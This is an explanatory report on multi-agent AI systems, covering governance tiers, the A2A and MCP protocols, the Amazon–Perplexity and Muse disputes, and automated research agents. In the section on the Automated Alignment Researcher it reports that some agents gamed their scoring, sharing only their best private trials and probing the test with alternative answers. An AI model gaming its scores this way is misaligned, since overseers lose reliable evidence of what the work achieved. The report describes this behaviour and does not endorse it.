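# Multi-agent ecosystems in science, industry and education: which agents communicate, who controls them and where the limits lie

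## What is a multi-agent ecosystem, and how does one agent reach another?

A multi-agent ecosystem is a changing population of AI agents, often with different owners, that can affect what the others know or do. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, but most of these agents still work separately. Since 2024, technology companies have published open protocols (shared rules for exchanging data) that let agents reach tools, databases and other agents. With these protocols, a purchasing agent at one company could send a request to a sales agent at another and receive a confirmed order without anyone reading the messages.

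Such an exchange raises questions long familiar in business and administration: who permitted it, what the permission covers, and who is liable when the result is wrong. The answers depend on who controls each agent and the route by which one agent affects the other.

### Agents, principals and channels

An agent works in a loop of planning, acting and observing, unlike a chatbot that returns one answer to each question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The report describes an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The model does the planning. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, and a "scaffold" adds particular tools, memory or access to services.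 Many copies of one design can run at once, and each is a separate agent because it has its own context, meaning the text and data that the model is working from at that moment. The report uses words such as "plan" and "negotiate" to describe the pattern of an agent's outputs, without implying human understanding or intent.

Every agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its instructions and permissions is called the deploying organisation. The two can be the same, but if a company gives each employee an assistant, the company is the deploying organisation and each employee is the principal of their own assistant.

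A shop might use an inventory agent to track its stock and an ordering agent to buy from suppliers. One supplier might run its own sales agent. To the shop, this is a counterparty agent, meaning that it takes part in the exchange but answers to a different principal.

A channel is any route by which one agent affects another. Reid and colleagues call this a "link" and include calls from one program to another, messages in ordinary language, and files that several agents read and write. Shared files are easy to overlook because they involve no conversation. Suppose the shop's manager and its stockroom supervisor each have an assistant agent, and both agents can edit the delivery calendar. The manager will be away on Tuesday, so the manager's agent moves that day's coffee delivery to the following Monday. On Wednesday the supervisor's agent reads the calendar, finds no coffee due before the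 weekend, and places a rush order with another supplier. The shop pays for two deliveries, although neither agent sent the other a message or had any record that the other existed. Finding out what happened would require the calendar's edit history, because a log of messages between agents would be empty.

This kind of contact is probably more common than deliberate connection. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents by design. They name two exceptions: different employees' assistants may interact through documents, calendars or codebases, as in the shop, and commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results is called an orchestrator. Handing over a task with some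 authority to carry it out is called delegation. Some customer-service systems use a simpler setup, where a router agent passes the whole query to one specialist agent and often only one agent is active at a time.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents with a channel between them. The word "ecosystem" suits the wider case in which agents come and go and no single owner chose them all. In both, each agent's behaviour depends on the others', so the whole can behave in ways that can't be predicted from any single agent's design. Separate tests of the manager's assistant and the supervisor's would have found nothing wrong with either.

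### Three forms of governance

The shop can prevent a second double delivery fairly easily, because it controls both assistants and the calendar. That would be harder if one of the agents belonged to the supplier. Reid and colleagues build their framework on this difference, sorting deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets its objectives and permissions, and controls the medium in which the agents interact. It trusts the agents because it knows where each one came from, having built or selected them itself. It can also correct problems itself. The shop, for example, can require a reason for every change to the calendar or take away one assistant's right to edit it. Buying an agent from a vendor does not by itself move the shop out of this tier. Where a vendor runs the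 agent or its underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that bind them all. The framework is partly contractual, covering obligations, liability and disputes, and partly technical, covering message formats, shared identity systems and monitoring. The participants may draw up the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace operator may impose them as a condition of entry. The participants' interests may coincide, as when banks cooperate against fraud, or diverge, as when a buyer and a seller both gain from a sale but differ over the price. Trust in this tier is mediated, meaning that each side relies on the framework for assurance about the other. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national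 regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

Here each organisation can correct faults only in its own agents, while the shared framework's terms and messaging infrastructure govern what passes between them. If the shop's agent orders too much coffee and the supplier accepts, the shop cannot undo the order alone. It needs the supplier's cooperation, the contract's dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues count any unit with governing authority as an organisation, so two divisions of one firm with different interests can also have a federated relationship.

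In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, with no common authority. An organisation cannot assume that it knows whose agent it is dealing with, or even that it is dealing with an agent, so the default is to distrust the other side and to contain and verify every interaction. The organisation can limit what its own agent is able to do, so that a hostile counterparty gains little. It can also join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, though they judge the infrastructure for this largely immature. Remedies beyond the organisation's own agents need collective action, because no party has the authority to make every participant carry an identity or to shut an agent down everywhere.

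An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, whatever their technical capabilities, but it can also enter a tier by accident. Suppose the shop puts a customer-service agent designed for people on its website, and a customer sends an agent to ask about a refund. The system now contains an agent that the shop does not govern, and Reid and colleagues warn against classing such a deployment as singular. It is federated if the customer has logged in, accepted the shop's terms and can be relied on to keep them, and open if nobody can identify the caller. The classification must therefore reflect who might contact the agent, rather than the typical user its designer had in mind. The tiers are an analytical scheme that the Gradient Institute drew from published research and consultations. They show who is in a position to act and are not based on measured failure rates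 for each tier.

### One exchange over A2A, step by step

Software agents exchanged messages long before language models existed. American researchers developed the message language KQML in the early 1990s, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published another, FIPA-ACL, later that decade. Both labelled each message with the act it performed, such as asking or informing, and agents needed a shared formal vocabulary to interpret the content. Language models let agents act on ordinary prose without such a vocabulary, but two agents may interpret the same sentence differently.

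Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents discover one another, exchange messages and track tasks. Google and partner companies launched it in April 2025, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. The current version appears to be 1.0.0. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* reports that the Java toolkit matched the final text of that version in April 2026, and API Evangelist (2026), a site about programming interfaces, still listed 1.0.0 as current at the end of July. Earlier descriptions of the protocol are partly out of date. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent software, lists changes including a new file name for the agent's description, new names for the operations and additional task states.

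The agent or application that makes a request is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server, or remote agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* separates the content of the exchange from the technical means of carrying it, so the same request can be sent in any of three standard formats. Suppose the shop's ordering agent is the client and needs 40 bags of coffee, and the supplier's sales agent supports A2A.

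The client first needs the Agent Card, a machine-readable description of the supplier's agent. A supplier can publish the card as a file named `agent-card.json` at a fixed location on its web domain, where any client can look for it. The client can also search a registry, a catalogue of cards, or a developer can enter the card's details in the client's settings in advance. A shop with one regular supplier would probably use the last method, since it requires no search.

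The card must contain the agent's name, a description, a version number, a list of skills, the addresses at which the agent accepts requests and the types of content it takes in and returns, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the data format of version 1. The preferred address comes first. Each skill, which the reference calls "largely a descriptive concept", has its own description and keywords and may include sample requests. The card may also state whether the agent can send live updates. The reference does not mark the provider as required, so a valid card can omit the name of the organisation behind the agent. An optional digital signature lets the client check that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but it does not show that the agent performs the listed skills well.

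Next the client logs in. The card states which login schemes the remote agent accepts, and A2A provides for five:

- an API key, which is a secret string that the client attaches to its requests
- the standard login methods of the web's HTTP protocol, such as a password or a bearer token
- OAuth 2.0, in which a separate server issues a token that covers named permissions
- OpenID Connect, which adds proof of identity to OAuth
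- mutual TLS, in which client and server each present a cryptographic certificate

In one OAuth procedure, a person approves the client's access, while in another the client logs in under its own identity without a person's involvement. Version 1 advises against an older procedure in which the client handles the user's password. Individual skills can have their own login requirements, and some agents show a more detailed card to clients that have logged in. The supplier might describe its general catalogue to everyone and its wholesale ordering skill only to known customers.

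The client can now send a message, which has an identifier, a role and one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The shop's agent might send one sentence asking for 40 bags, or a form with fields for product, quantity and delivery date. The form leaves less to interpretation, although Reid and colleagues point out that even a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to two organisations. The role is "user" for messages from the client and "agent" for messages from the server. The shop's agent's request is therefore labelled "user", as it would be if the shop's manager had typed it.

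The remote agent may answer a simple question with just a message. An order takes longer, so the supplier's agent creates a task, which is A2A's unit of work. The task has an identifier, a state, a message history and, eventually, results. The client can request the current state at any time, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the server an address to notify, which suits work that runs for hours or days. A task can pass through the following states.

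| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has received the task | Work starts, or the agent declines |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | A pause or a final state |
| Input required | The remote agent needs an answer from the client | Work resumes after the reply |
| Authorisation required | The remote agent needs a credential or an approval | Work resumes after the authorisation |
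| Completed | The remote agent reports that it has finished | Nothing further |
| Failed | An error ended the work | Nothing further |
| Canceled | The work stopped after a request to cancel | Nothing further |
| Rejected | The remote agent declined the task | Nothing further |

Two of these states pause the task. If the order does not specify whole beans or ground coffee, the supplier's agent sets the task to "input required" and attaches a question. The client may well find the answer in the shop's own records. It replies with a message that carries the same task identifier, and the work continues.

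"Authorisation required" means that a permission is missing, and more information will not supply it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, gives the example of an agent that is asked to restart a company's live payment service. The agent stops partway through the task and replies that the restart needs approval. The documentation of AG2, a toolkit for building agents, classes this as an interruption rather than an end to the task, although its software reports it to the client's developer as an error. A2A provides the signal, but according to AGNTCY the protocol deliberately leaves what surrounds it to the people who build the system. The shop and its supplier would have to decide for themselves who may approve a large order and how the approval reaches the sales agent.

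The remaining four states are final, and a task that reaches one accepts no more messages. If the shop notices after completion that it wanted 30 bags, its agent has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one. The client may ask to cancel a running task, but the specification does not guarantee success, because the work may already have finished or reached a stage that the remote agent cannot interrupt.

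The remote agent returns the result as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. An artifact consists of the same kinds of parts as a message, so the supplier's agent could return a confirmation as a document, as structured data with an order number and a delivery date, or as both. The client can check the artifact against its request, for example to see whether the confirmed quantity is 40. But the remote agent itself reports the task as "completed", and A2A includes no independent check that anyone has packed the coffee.

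### Connecting an agent to tools

The ordering agent also has to check how much coffee is on the shelves, which it can do without another agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. IBM gives the similar example of a retail store whose inventory agent uses MCP to work with the store's data. The agent sends a query in a fixed format and the database returns a number in a single exchange.

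The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, based on what receives the request. A tool, such as the project's example of a calculator, has well-defined inputs and outputs, performs a specific function and often keeps no memory of earlier calls. A remote agent may need several exchanges to work out what the client wants, may take days, and may stop to ask a question. A2A has tasks, states and pauses to handle this, though they would be of little use for a stock query.

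The protocols also differ in what the client learns about the other side. Over MCP, an agent receives a description of the inputs a tool accepts and directs each call itself. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client gets "a card, a task ID, and the states it passes through", as the Agentic AI Foundation puts it, but cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. In the shop, the ordering agent would use MCP to reach the stock database and A2A to reach the supplier.

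The boundary is less firm in practice than the recommendation suggests. A developer can place an agent behind an MCP tool, so that a call that looks like a database query actually starts another language model with its own tools. An organisation that wants to know which agents its own agents can reach has to examine its MCP and A2A connections, as well as the shared files and calendars that involve neither protocol.

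### What the protocol does not settle

A client that already has a supplier's card can follow the steps above, but finding a suitable supplier is harder. A2A's documentation recommends registries, but the A2A Project's *agent discovery* stated in 2025 that the protocol defined no standard interface for querying one. Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a copy of the later documentation from March 2026, still lists none. A client built to search one registry may therefore need new code to search another. A registry's operator also decides which agents appear in it and in what order, much as a search engine does for websites.

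Several groups are working on this gap. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a July draft at the body that develops internet standards, surveys the mechanisms in use or under construction without recommending any for a given task. They include fixed web locations, directory services and extensions to the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A Linux Foundation working group has drafted a more specific proposal. According to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a domain would publish one catalogue of all its agents and MCP servers, with information on how to verify them, and registries could collect these catalogues. Both drafts could change or lapse before anyone adopts them.

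Opacity lets a supplier accept orders through its agent without revealing its stock system, its pricing rules or the model it uses, and few companies would connect their agents to strangers on other terms. But it also makes it harder for the client to trace what went wrong. The shop sees only the messages, states and artifacts that the supplier's agent returns, and the server may send back less of the message history than the client requests. If the supplier's agent passed part of the order to a haulage company's agent, the task has no field reserved for recording that. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and Reid and colleagues observe that such logs do not combine into one record unless the parties build shared infrastructure for the purpose. The shop could establish that its coffee came late without being able to find out which agent caused the delay.

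A valid credential shows that the client holds the right key or token, but not that the principal wanted the request or that the client should have made it. If the ordering agent misreads a stock report and asks for 4,000 bags where the shop needs 40, the login still succeeds, the message is in the correct format, and the supplier's agent accepts the task. A2A does require a server to limit each client to the tasks that it has permission to see. This protects other customers' orders from the shop's agent, but it does not prevent the shop's agent from placing a mistaken order.

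The shop and its supplier could try to close this gap with an extension, A2A's mechanism for adding information that the core protocol lacks. The ordering agent might attach a field with its spending limit, and the sales agent might refuse any order above it. AGNTCY quotes A2A's own guide to extensions, which instructs developers to treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input. A spending limit sent this way is the ordering agent's claim about itself, and the agent could attach a false one if it has misread a stock report or an attacker controls it. The supplier would need to check the limit against a source that the ordering agent cannot alter, such as a contract on file or a credential that the shop's bank has signed.

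## Which agents communicate in industry, and who sets the terms?

The shop's order for 40 bags of coffee followed a protocol that both companies had adopted. Companies could place such orders today, but there is little evidence that many do. In the best-documented encounters between one company's agent and another company's systems, a customer instead sends a shopping agent to a website built for people, and the website's owner tries to keep it out.

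### How much agents communicate

When Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry in mid-2026, commercial agents had appeared in most sectors, and two kinds of deployment dominated. Inside companies, staff used agents for work that a person or program could check, such as writing code, researching a question or arranging meetings. With customers, companies used agents with a narrow job and strict limits. Such an agent might extract details from customers' documents, or answer queries by following a handbook and decline to answer when it finds no relevant source. Mistakes in front of customers damage a company's reputation, and companies in some sectors, such as financial services, must also satisfy regulators.

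Neither kind of agent has much need to contact other agents, which helps explain why Reid and colleagues found designed connections rare outside coding tools. They expected efficiency gains if organisations later linked agents from several business functions. Coding is probably the exception because a program can test the output, so an orchestrator can quickly check whether each worker agent has done its part. Misunderstandings are unlikely in customer-service systems that route each query to one specialist agent, but the specialist has limited freedom to solve unusual problems.

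This picture comes from a small group. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for consultation on industry practice, and they give no count of organisations, agents or connections. They don't name manufacturing or logistics among their sectors, although companies there constantly send one another orders. "Rare" is therefore the impression of people who know their own sectors well rather than a measured rate. Reid and colleagues call their account a snapshot of a rapidly moving field.

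*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This figure doesn't show how many companies have agents that communicate with each other, because a company trying out one isolated assistant counts the same as one with fifty connected agents. Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

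Vendors' announcements of A2A support are weak evidence for a similar reason. They show that a product can send and receive the protocol's messages, but a customer may never connect it to another organisation's agent. A proper measure of use would count the tasks that agents from different organisations completed together. Outsiders would struggle to compile this count because each organisation keeps its own logs and A2A hides what happens inside a remote agent.

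### What developers disclose about their agents

Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers tell the public about the most widely used agents. They started with 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met their conditions at the end of 2025. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps, make changes in its environment and cope with loosely worded instructions. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example with at least 10,000 searches for the product or a company value of at least $1 billion. The public had to be able to use the agent for general tasks without writing software. The list contains 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser-based agents and 13 platforms for automating business workflows.

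The researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, drawing on websites, documentation, demonstrations and published papers. Seven of them each covered a subject, such as safety, across all the agents, and at least one colleague checked every entry. They did not test how any agent behaved.

The Index describes autonomy using an existing five-level scale that names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These roles range from directing the work as an operator to only watching it as an observer. The Index includes only agents at or above the collaborator level, at which the user and agent plan and carry out the task together, so it doesn't show how common less autonomous products are.

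Developers disclosed least in the two categories that a counterparty would most want to know about, one on safety, evaluation and impact and the other on "ecosystem interaction", which covers how an agent identifies itself, which interoperability standards it supports and how it behaves on the web. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields overall, and for 135 of the 240 fields related to safety. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

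Most of the agents also do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. A company that wants separate rules for agents must therefore recognise them by other means, or it will apply its rules for people to them. Even if it recognises an agent, it may know little about the agent's safeguards. The underlying model is easier to guess because nearly all the indexed agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two companies negotiating through rival products may well be using the same model.

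Developers may keep their safeguards private, so an empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, but the developers of only four agents had commented substantively. The Index also leaves out companies' internal systems and specialised agents, so it would not include the shop's ordering agent if the shop had commissioned that agent only for ordering.

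### Platform terms and direct contracts

In federated governance, the rules that bind two companies' agents can come from a platform's operator or from a contract between the companies. Suppose the shop buys its coffee on an online marketplace. The operator decides whether agents may enter, how they must identify themselves and which pages they can read. The shop gets one set of terms for hundreds of suppliers, and the operator can remove a supplier whose agent misbehaves. But the shop has little influence over those terms, and the operator may have other interests, such as advertising income, that give it a reason to prefer customers who look at the pages themselves.

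A shop and its supplier can agree in a direct contract which agent may place orders, up to what value, and what happens when one of them makes a mistake. Both help set the terms, but they must negotiate again with each new partner. This is easier for a small shop with one regular supplier than for a retailer with thousands.

Under either arrangement, an agent needs its principal's permission to act and the other side's permission to access its systems. A supplier that receives orders over A2A controls access by requiring agents to log in with a valid credential before they can place an order. An agent that operates a web browser can get around this control by using its principal's existing account, and the website may record the visit as an ordinary customer's. The website's owner has a contract with the customer but may have none with the company that built the agent, and may not know that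 an agent is present.

### May a platform refuse its customer's agent?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have disagreed since 2024 over who sets the terms for AI agents in Amazon's store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes the dispute as Amazon's complaint presents it. Amazon first contacted Perplexity in November 2024 about "Buy with Pro", a feature that made purchases for paying subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. By Amazon's account, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms, then broke the agreement. Amazon detected a new Perplexity agent in its store in the summer of 2025, complained again in August and sued in November.

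The Assistant is an optional AI agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. A user can tell it to find a product on Amazon and buy it. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Cooley, Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the short label that software sends when it requests a page, and allow them only on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's.

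Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and California's equivalent. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably succeed because it had not authorised the access. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that the customers' permission to use their accounts made no difference. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the platform and its principal.

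The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The judges asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and did not hold that a customer's permission overrides the platform's.

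Their answer depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser then carries them out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and other organisations told the court in a brief that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's, and the judges found this consistent with both companies' descriptions.

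The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and classed the Assistant as a tool. They took access to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself count as entry. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* concludes more broadly that a developer is not automatically responsible for what an agent does, even one it built and supplies with instructions.

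Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address and payment details at the checkout. Amazon had replied that filling in a form is passive, whereas the Assistant navigates the store on instructions from Perplexity, which had itself compared the Assistant's behaviour to that of an efficient human shopper. Rijo notes that the judges did not choose between the comparisons. The harder question of which one fits better remains open, because the Assistant runs where a browser does but acts like a hired shopper.

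Outside the anti-hacking statute, the argument is about who should decide how people shop. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says should respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision on whether to take part. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also complained about a different company's agent. Amazon said the agent appears to capture and store customers' login details, and that it bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so people see products that do not reflect their shopping history. Both complaints could apply to many agents.

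Perplexity defends the right of internet users to choose whichever AI they want. In its response to the lawsuit, quoted by The Indian Express, it accused Amazon of trying to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the store's advertising. The complaint about personalisation and the remark about eyeballs both concern agents skipping the parts of a page that a shop designed for people. Customers probably lose some useful suggestions and escape some unwanted advertisements. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to customers' interests, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

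The delivery-app comparison is strongest when the agent's developer acts as an intermediary with its own accounts and servers, as Perplexity did with "Buy with Pro", and weaker when customers run the software on their own computers and log in with their own accounts. A restaurant can decline to appear in an app, but it does not usually decide which phone its customers call from. The security argument for Amazon applies more broadly, because stolen login details harm the customer and the shop wherever the agent runs.

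### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place. Ten days later, Amazon began to block Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched that month. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's Conditions of Use.

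Amazon had few other ways to refuse Muse. Website owners commonly publish a file called robots.txt, which lists automated visitors by name and the pages each should not visit. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that, two days after the block began, Amazon's file disallowed the entire site for 99 named agents, including three of Meta's. Muse was not among them, because Meta's documentation gives no name for it. Meta had said at launch that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Even with a name to list, Amazon would have needed Meta's cooperation, because robots.txt cannot enforce its rules.

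The Conditions of Use are limited in a different way, because they are an agreement between Amazon and the shopper to which Meta is not a party. Yet Amazon's complaints are about Meta's conduct. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit, and that the agent does not identify itself and appears to store login details. Amazon also asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. Because the companies have no contract that would let Amazon enforce its rules against Meta, Amazon can most easily enforce them against its own customers.

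Meta's and Amazon's accounts of the login details are compatible. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, because whatever a user shares goes into secure storage from which the agent can use it. If so, Meta's system does hold the details, as Amazon suspects, but the model that does the shopping never reads them. The arrangement's safety depends on the storage, which an outside shop has no obvious way to inspect.

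On 21 September, the day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin notes that Amazon's case now relies on contract law, which the August ruling had left available to it. Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reports that Perplexity asked for dismissal at a hearing on 20 November, but the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

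The judge ruled by 1 December, removing part of the amended suit but letting Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go forward (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so Amazon has yet to prove them. The separate treatment of phones and tablets may still matter, because the August ruling rested on a browser that runs on the user's computer and contacts Amazon from there. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's own servers contact its store when the customer uses an iPhone, much of that reasoning would no longer apply.

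An American platform can currently ask agents to stay out, block those it recognises and enforce its terms against its customers. In the Ninth Circuit, however, it cannot rely on anti-hacking law against the developer of an agent that runs on the customer's own machine. A shop that sends its agent to buy on such a platform cannot count on access, since the platform may change its terms or start detecting the agent at any time.

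### A simulated market between businesses

Amazon's store was built for human shoppers. A market in which agents represent both buyers and sellers would need its own rules, and a simulation published by Harvard Business Review tested four of them. The researchers also ran an exploratory survey of 55 executives who work on finding business customers, according to Infobae's Spanish version of the article. Only 45% agreed that their company was prepared for a market in which agents generate or accept sales leads on its behalf.

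In the simulation, agents represented companies that might do business with each other. An exchange could move from first contact to evaluation and then to commitment. The researchers varied four rules drawn from platform theory and practice and observed how far the exchanges got.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the exchange | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| How much commercially relevant information companies disclosed | Helped | Consistently |
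| How much the agents could decide for themselves | Helped | Mainly between evaluation and commitment |
| Whether agents could see signals of a counterparty's reputation | Helped | Mainly in attracting attention and in evaluation |
| How rigidly a protocol structured the interaction | Hindered | Early and middle stages |

Disclosure was the only rule that helped consistently. An agent can judge whether a deal is possible if it has details of a supplier's products, quantities and terms, but has to guess if it has only marketing language. The researchers therefore advise companies to publish structured, machine-readable descriptions of their products. Reputation signals made agents more likely to engage with a counterparty, propose an exploratory meeting and rate the opportunity as viable.

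Surprisingly, structured protocols reduced progress in the simulation, although platforms usually impose a fixed procedure to make dealings orderly. The researchers conclude that rules should leave agents useful discretion. One possible explanation is that a rigid sequence stops a language model from adapting its questions to information it has just received.

This is not evidence against A2A, because the simulation varied how strictly the rules governed the course of a conversation, and agents using A2A can still negotiate in ordinary prose. A marketplace that made every agent complete the same ten steps in the same order would be closer to what the simulation tested.

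The results also depend on treating progress as success, although a procedure that reduces progress by ending unsuitable deals early might benefit the companies. When reputation signals led agents to class more opportunities as viable, the agents may have spotted good partners or simply become less critical. The published account omits the models used, the number of runs and the size of any effect. Companies can draw ideas from it to test, but a platform owner cannot use it to estimate how much trade a stricter procedure would prevent.

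The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted have so far made the opposite choice and keep their customer-facing agents on strict procedures. The simulation suggests that this caution could lose them deals. But they are cautious because of the harm a mistaken commitment would do, and the published results don't measure that harm.

The researchers also advise caution. They recommend small pilots in tasks such as finding or screening suppliers, with limited permissions, explicit decision rules and a review before an agent affects a real commitment. They also advise companies to decide in advance when a person takes over. The shop could follow this advice by letting its agent compare coffee suppliers and ask for prices, while the manager speaks to the preferred supplier and approves the first order.

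## Which agents communicate in science, and who directs them?

Research groups divide their work among people who read the literature, write code, run experiments and check one another's results. Agents that take over these jobs also exchange results, but so far mostly within a single project. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) observe in *A Society of Researchers* that most current systems either organise one project at a time or leave a population of agents unorganised.

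Less commonly, some platforms link agents, databases and laboratory instruments that belong to different institutions, and a few venues let outside agents publish or criticise research. A research group can direct its own team of agents in detail. The operator of a linked platform shares control with the institutions that own the equipment. An open venue can set rules for submissions but has no authority over how owners build their agents.

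### Teams inside one project

Teams of research agents often follow a pipeline or a planner. A pipeline fixes the order of the stages in advance, while a planner is an orchestrator that decides each agent's next step as the work proceeds. Asaria and colleagues class Google's AI co-scientist as a planner. Its agents propose, debate and revise biomedical hypotheses, and experiments have supported some of the results, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025). The Virtual Lab, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, takes a project from question to paper. Its agents designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19.

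One group owns all the agents in such a team, so it can give each a different role and different tools. Glia, a system for computer engineering, has two agents. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes how they develop code that assigns each language model request to a machine in a cluster. The "Researcher" reads and edits the code and runs simulations. The "Supervisor" has no tools and cannot see the code. It reads the task description and the Researcher's output, asks questions, and points out directions the Researcher has overlooked. Glia's developers withheld the tools so that the Supervisor would remain an independent reviewer instead of becoming a second worker.

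People direct Glia mainly by choosing the task, the simulator that scores the code, and the budget. In the standard setup, the Researcher gets 15 simulation runs, and one optimisation may cost about $30.

The Automated Alignment Researcher gives its agents more freedom. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. Each copy starts with a different and deliberately vague research direction, works in an isolated environment, and posts findings to a shared forum. The developers found that the agents did better without a prescribed workflow. But some agents exploited the scoring system, for instance by running many trials in private and sharing only the best. Others submitted alternative answers to the same test question and used the scores to infer the correct one. Because all nine work towards the same score, a flaw in it can misdirect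 the whole team even if every agent has sensible instructions.

### When a "multi-agent" system has one agent

Akhbari counts a component of an automated research system as an agent only if it has a memory that persists from one turn to the next and that other agents cannot see. A critic that keeps such notes as it reads successive drafts is an agent, but one started afresh for each draft is a "module", which Akhbari groups with tools. By this definition, a system drawn as a planner, several coders and a critic may have only one agent, with the rest being brief calls to a language model.

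By this test, AI Scientist-v2 contains one agent, although it takes an open topic in machine learning to a finished manuscript. A manager carries the research agenda through four stages, from a working prototype to final tests that remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. Within each stage, separate model calls plan experiments and write code, but they keep no memory of their own. SimpleTES, which searches for solutions to scientific problems, and ml-intern, Hugging Face's tool for machine-learning engineers, also have one agent each. Akhbari applies the vocabulary to ten systems and finds a single agent in these three.

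A system can also have many agents that never message each other. AIRA₂ runs eight workers at once in its main experiments, each in its own container. When a worker finishes, the system scores its solution and stores it in a database. Later workers are given solutions from the database to improve. The database is a communication channel, like the shop's delivery calendar.

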